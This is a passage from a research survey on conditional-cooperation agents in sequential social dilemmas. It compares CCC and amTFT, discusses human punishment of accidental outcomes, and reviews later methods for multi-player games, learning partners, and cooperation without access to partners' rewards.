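In the risky version, CCC's Safety score falls from −4.6 to −12.2 and its IncentC score changes sign. A partner earns 5.7 points more by defecting against a CCC agent than by cooperating with it, so the rule rewards defection, which it was supposed to discourage.

The scores explain why. In ordinary Pong, a defector earns 12.3 points against a cooperator, who ends up with −24.3. Those are the totals one would expect if the defector scored about 12 goals and the cooperator none. The risky scores also put the defector's earnings at about 12. Each goal has a 90% chance of costing the opponent nothing, so the chance that all 12 cost nothing is

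$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28.$$

In roughly 28% of games, then, a cooperator could face a defector for the whole game and lose nothing. A CCC agent in such a game would keep cooperating throughout. Changing $q$ or $\alpha$ would not help, because the agent's rewards are the same as they would be with a cooperative partner, so any threshold high enough to detect the defector would also classify a cooperator as one.

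In the remaining games the evidence often comes late. There is a 53% chance that the first six goals are all harmless, in which case the defector can collect half its usual winnings before the agent loses a point. When the first loss comes, the agent loses 20 points at once. Playing selfishly from then on recovers only one point at a time, and there isn't enough of the game left to win them all back.

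The long-run theorem still holds. In a game ten times as long, a defector would score about 120 goals at the same rate, and the chance that none of them did any damage would be about three in a million. But 1,000 steps is too short to average out this much noise. A cooperator loses 24 points on average from twelve goals, with a standard deviation of about 21.

An amTFT agent avoids the problem because its running debit measures what the partner gains by cheating. The scorer gains 1 point per goal in both versions, whether or not the opponent loses points, so the agent can respond before it loses anything itself. Its IncentC score hardly changes, at 2.5 compared with 2.6. Peysakhovich and Lerer note only that it needs larger batches of simulations when rewards are this random.

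The scores in risky Pong are noisy. They imply that a cooperator ends up with about −29 against a defector, although conceding 12 goals should lose it only 24 points on average. An error of about 5 points would not explain the gap of 9 between CCC and amTFT on Safety, but it is a reason not to rely on the smaller differences. However, amTFT does worse than CCC when paired with itself. Two amTFT agents average −3.6 each in risky Pong, closer to the −5.8 of mutual defection than to the zero of perfect cooperation, while two CCC agents average −0.2. This is partly because CCC often fails to detect defection.

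### Judging outcomes and judging intentions

amTFT, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "intention-based", judges an action by the consequences one could expect when the partner took it, without trying to infer what the partner was thinking. Its judgment can differ from CCC's when chance affects the action's result.

Psychologists have studied the same difference in people. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player divide $10 with another by choosing one of three dice to roll. Four faces of the selfish die gave the roller all the money, one split it evenly, and one gave it all to the partner. A second die usually produced an even split, and a third usually gave everything to the partner. The choice of die revealed what the roller wanted, but any die could produce any of the three divisions.

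The partner could then add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or take up to $9 away, at no cost to himself. Before learning what the roller had done, he committed to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result. Both players knew that the experimenters would carry out the response in only one game in ten. A selfish roller would usually go unpunished, so choosing a fair die was a more credible sign of goodwill.

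The result of the roll mattered much more than the choice of die. On average, partners gave $4.29 less after a selfish result than after an even split, but only $1.47 less when the roller chose the selfish die instead of the fair one. Of the 30 partners, 11 responded to the result alone and 14 to both the result and the die. None responded to the die alone, and the other five added $9 whatever happened. Confusion about the dice probably doesn't explain this, because when Cushman and colleagues asked the partners to guess which die the roller would pick, 28 of the 30 justified the guess by the die's most probable result.

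People also consider whether a partner had control over the result, though. In another version of the experiment, the roller had to use a single die that made all three divisions equally likely. Partners still gave less after a selfish result, but the difference was $2.17, about half as large as when the roller had a choice. A CCC agent makes no such allowance, because a lost point lowers its total by the same amount whatever caused it.

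Cushman and colleagues suggest that people may punish accidents out of a habit formed in repeated dealings. It can be worth teaching someone you will meet again to take more care, provided they have some control over what happens. Results are also harder to fake than good intentions. This explanation remains a conjecture, because neither reason applied in the experiment, where strangers played once and had no chance to deceive each other. Both apply in a long game against a partner of unknown type, which is the situation CCC was designed for.

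Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a simplified version of the experiment with two dice, and take the finding as evidence that people rely on rules of thumb that work fairly well in many situations. An agent that plays with people will have to expect them to punish bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer also concede that people care about fairness and social norms as well as the total payoff, while the agents' cooperative policies maximize only the total payoff.

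Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that to solve social dilemmas, agents will need to consider intentions in short games and games without reward ergodicity, and outcomes where the partner's actions are hidden. They did not build an agent that combines the two. Such an agent could do better in risky Pong, where it would see both the shot and the score, but in Fishery it would still have only its own catch to judge by.

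## How later research used, criticized and replaced the approach

Later researchers mostly discussed CCC together with amTFT, and their criticisms usually apply to both. Eccles and colleagues class both as "planning" methods for two players, which learn a cooperative and a selfish policy in advance and switch between them by a hand-written rule. A CCC agent decides by all its rewards since the start of the game, though Eccles and colleagues write that it decides by its recent rewards.

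Eccles and colleagues object that real reciprocity comes in degrees, works in groups, doesn't require seeing other people's rewards, and can be learned during play.

### More than two players

A CCC agent's reward can show that somebody cheated but not who did it. Suppose five players each get 1 point per round, which they can keep or put into a pool. The game triples the pool and splits it equally among all five. If everyone contributes, each player gets 3, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. If one player keeps their point while the other four contribute, that player ends up with 3.4 and the others get 2.4 each.

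A lone contributor gets 0.6, so with a slack of 0.05 the CCC threshold is 2.88. One persistent cheat pushes a CCC agent's reward below that threshold. When the agent then stops contributing, the cheat loses 0.6 per round, but so does each of the three innocent players. If those three are also CCC agents, all four stop contributing and everyone gets 1. A slack above 0.25 would prevent this collapse, but it would also let one player cheat forever.

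Seeing its partners' actions would show the agent which one cheated, but it would still need a way to punish only that player. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) say they studied only two players because of these two problems, since the agent then has only one partner who could cheat or be punished.

For larger groups, Eccles and colleagues replaced the switching rule with a learned tendency to imitate. They trained one selfish learner, the "innovator", alongside "imitators" that lost reward whenever they were more or less helpful than the innovator. An imitator measured the innovator's helpfulness by how much each of the innovator's actions changed the imitator's expected future reward. It multiplied the weight of past actions by 0.95 at each step, so the effect of both helpful and harmful actions soon faded.

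In Cleanup, five players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Selfish learners do badly. With four imitators, the innovator learned to clean occasionally, and the imitators joined in. When Eccles and colleagues then trained several copies of this innovator together without imitators, the copies soon became more selfish.

The imitators did less well in Coins, where they beat selfish learners but didn't reach amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think switching between two sharply different policies gives a learning partner a clearer signal, and they suggest combining this switching with a learned measure of what to reciprocate. Their own measure requires the imitator to see the innovator's situation and actions, so it wouldn't work in Fishery.

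Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, approached larger groups by changing what each agent wants. Their agents keep a running total of every player's rewards, weighted towards recent ones, and lose reward when the totals differ. If $e_i$ is player $i$'s total and $r_i$ its latest reward, the agent maximizes the long-run sum of

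$$u_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0),$$

where $N$ is the number of players, $a$ is the weight on being behind and $b$ the weight on being ahead. An agent that dislikes being ahead has a reason to do its share of the cleaning. One that dislikes being behind has a reason to punish players who take too much. The method helped groups cooperate even when only a few agents had these preferences. Unlike a CCC agent, though, an agent of this kind must know what everyone else earned.

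### Partners that learn during play

A CCC agent's policies are fixed before the game begins. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché cite CCC and amTFT as methods that train their policies offline and then sustain cooperation by threatening punishment. They argue that many agents will keep learning after deployment, so their builders need to consider how that learning could be exploited.

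Peysakhovich and Lerer deliberately left out shaping a partner's learning over many games. They contrasted research on that problem with their own setting, a single game against an unknown partner, and suggested combining the two.

In Clifton and Riché's "learning game", each builder chooses a learning algorithm and is scored on how well it does over the whole interaction. Clifton and Riché look for a pair of algorithms that maximizes some measure of total welfare and that neither builder would gain by abandoning. Their candidate algorithm, called learning tit-for-tat, learns one policy that maximizes the sum of both players' rewards and another that minimizes the partner's reward.

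To decide which to use, the agent fits two models to the partner's actions, one with the assumption that the partner is learning to maximize the joint reward and one without that assumption. If the second model fits clearly better, the agent punishes for one episode of 20 steps. It also announces the punishment, and an agent that is being punished doesn't punish back, which avoids the deadlock that can occur between two CCC agents.

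The designer must choose how much better the unrestricted model has to fit, much as a designer using CCC must choose its slack. Clifton and Riché compared a strict and a lenient setting in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 4,000 steps, two strict agents averaged −1.28 and −1.20, while two lenient ones averaged −1.11 each, presumably because they raised fewer false alarms. But an opponent that simulated the lenient test and defected only when it expected to go undetected averaged −0.98, while the lenient agent averaged −1.41. In longer runs, both sides ended up cooperating.

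These experiments address the problem of continued learning, but only where both players can see the full state of the game and each other's actions and rewards. Clifton and Riché leave games with hidden information to future work.

### Cooperation as the largest total

CCC's cooperative policy maximizes the sum of both players' rewards, however unequally it divides them. This does little harm in Coins and Fishery, because the players have the same opportunities and both benefit from cooperating. In Cleanup, the largest total requires some players to clean while others eat. Eccles and colleagues point out that training for the collective reward then leaves open who does which job, so it doesn't yield a unique policy. Two agents that have both learned to eat will not cooperate well, so the CCC theorem's assumption that these policies are interchangeable doesn't hold.

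In CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of the game, Morri and colleagues tested an established algorithm that maximizes the players' combined reward. The total was high, but the players' shares were very unequal.

Peysakhovich and Lerer defend the sum of the players' rewards as a goal, calling it a "natural focal point" in symmetric games like their own. In the amTFT paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich add that a designer who prefers another goal can train for that goal instead without changing the rest of the method. They don't try to say which goal is right.

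The same substitution should work for CCC's threshold, because a selfish partner still lowers the agent's reward under any measure of welfare that rises with each player's reward.

Training is harder to adapt because, as Clifton and Riché note, standard reinforcement learning methods rely on a goal that can be broken down into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. The sum of two players' totals can be broken down this way, but the Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' gains, cannot. If one player gets a point today and the other gets a point tomorrow, the product of their totals is 1, but the product of their rewards is 0 on both days. An agent trained on the daily products would get no reward for taking turns.

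### Training without the partner's rewards

During play, a CCC agent needs to know only its own rewards, but training its two policies requires the partner's rewards as well.

Peysakhovich and Lerer don't discuss the need to know the partner's rewards during training as a limitation. Their amTFT paper comes closest to addressing it, by assuming that the agent has access to the whole game during training and meets its unknown partner only afterwards. This is reasonable if everybody values a fish equally, but much less so if two companies build the agents and neither knows what the other's agent is trying to achieve. Clifton and Riché, whose method has the same requirement, call it perhaps their most restrictive assumption, since a builder could gain by misreporting its agent's rewards.

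Morri and colleagues, who cite the amTFT paper but not the CCC paper, remove this requirement for two players. Their agent learns a function $Q(s, a_1, a_2)$, the future reward it expects in state $s$ when it takes action $a_1$ and its partner takes $a_2$. It also learns to predict the partner's reply $\hat{a}_2$ to each of its own actions. To estimate how the partner fares, it swaps the two actions and asks what it would earn in the partner's place:

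$$Q^C(s, a_1, a_2) = Q(s, a_1, a_2) + w\,Q(s, \hat{a}_2, a_1).$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the partner's position counts. Maximizing $Q^C$ gives the cooperative policy, and changing the plus sign to a minus gives a policy for harming the partner. The two players must have the same actions and face the same kind of game, though their payoffs may differ in size.

The switching rule keeps a running sum of shortfalls,

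$$G_t = \max(0,\, G_{t-1} + \delta_t),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the value the agent expected from a cooperative partner minus the value of what the partner actually did. When $G_t$ passes a limit, the agent uses the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, resets the sum and returns to cooperation. Morri and colleagues take this sum from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial inspection, which makes their rule another relative of the quality-control chart that Radner had in mind.

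Because the sum can't fall below zero, the partner can't build up credit through good behavior, which fixes one of CCC's weaknesses. The agent also judges each action by its expected value, as amTFT does, so it would still detect a defection that happened to do no harm, as some do in risky Pong. It can do this only because it sees the partner's actions.

Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a partner that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximize its own reward. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair gets a total of 6 points per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Two PPO learners ended with a total of 2. When the agent used only its cooperative policy, the PPO partner got 3.7 points per round and the agent only 0.7. When the agent could switch policies, the pair's total reached 5.99, whether the agent learned its policies beforehand or during the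 same games.

The Traveler's Dilemma was harder. Each player names a number from 2 to 10, and whoever names the lower number earns a bonus at the other's expense. The joint payoff rose from 14 to 19.3 out of a possible 20 with policies learned beforehand, but only to 16.8 when the agent learned during play.

In CleanUp-Lite, switching did worse than steady cooperation. Over five runs, the joint payoff was 14 ± 5 for two PPO learners, 18 ± 5 for PPO with a steady cooperator, and 16 ± 2 for PPO with a switching agent. The ranges overlap, so the order may be due to chance. A plausible reason for it is that the switching agent punished its partner mainly by "zapping" it, which kept it from acting, and so from cleaning, for five rounds. The PPO player did clean somewhat more when it faced the switching agent, but not enough to make up the difference. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment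 helps less when the main difficulty is coordination.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a similar idea in groups. They cite Peysakhovich and Lerer for the practice of adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own, and look for a method that doesn't need those rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the same model to the other agents' observations and actions, and uses the predictions in preferences such as inequity aversion.

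They tested this in Cleanup, a game about restraint in harvesting apples, and a game in which some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave. In all three, the best version earned more in total than PPO learners without social preferences. In Cleanup and the lever game, it matched agents that saw everyone's true rewards. Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup did better with estimated rewards than with true ones, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In the harvesting game, agents that saw the true rewards earned the highest total, though one agent received nearly all the extra.

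The method works best when all agents value the same things. If they don't, an agent estimates only the reward it would have received in another's place. Mohamed and colleagues also found a problem with judging agents by their past rewards, as CCC does. An agent that has just cleaned the river has low past rewards, even though the apples it will soon eat are about to grow. They therefore tested versions that add an estimate of future rewards.

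The methods differ in what they need to know about other players:

| Method | Others' rewards | Others' actions |
|---|---|---|
| CCC | In training | No |
| amTFT | In training | Yes |
| Inequity aversion | Yes | No |
| Imitators | No | Yes |
| Learning tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | No | Yes |
| Self-referenced preferences | No | In training |

Every method that does not use other players' rewards uses their actions instead. None of them would let two players learn to cooperate in Fishery if each could see only its own half of the lake and its own catch throughout training.

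### Understanding a partner and hearing from others

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research program built on four aids to cooperation: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It uses tit-for-tat as an example of understanding. A tit-for-tat agent doesn't need to reason about its partner, but its rules fit how the partner is likely to respond and are clear enough for the partner to understand.

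By this standard, CCC is a modest achievement. Its threshold includes a prediction of how much a cooperative partner will bring in, but that partner can't easily work out the rule. In Fishery, the partner can't see the agent's total or its threshold, so it can learn that it is being punished only from its own catch. Dafoe and colleagues also doubt that agents can usually work out a partner's strategy from behavior alone. They recommend learning about its causes, such as the partner's preferences and private information. CCC avoids this difficulty by not trying to identify the strategy, but it therefore responds to bad luck as if it were defection.

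Communication can give an agent information that its own rewards don't. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that rely on imperfect reports of each other's conduct. Their work starts from research on reputation and cites neither the CCC paper nor the amTFT paper. In their main game, one agent can give up some of its own reward to give another a larger benefit. Donors become recipients in the next round, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor directly and can only tell the whole group what the donor did.

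If reports are truthful and donors refuse to help known defectors, an agent that gives now can expect help in the next round. Cooperation can then be stable as long as the benefit of being helped, discounted by one round, is at least as large as what the donor gives up. Universal defection is also stable, so the theory doesn't determine what the agents will do.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025. Without reports, six never cooperated, and the most cooperative, GPT-4o mini, did so 36% of the time. With reports, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%, although some models' results varied widely between runs.

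Reports can be false, just as a low reward can result from bad luck. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two, because they checked the reports against their own experience. Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the reports with a bare 0 or 1 and didn't tell the agents which meant "good".
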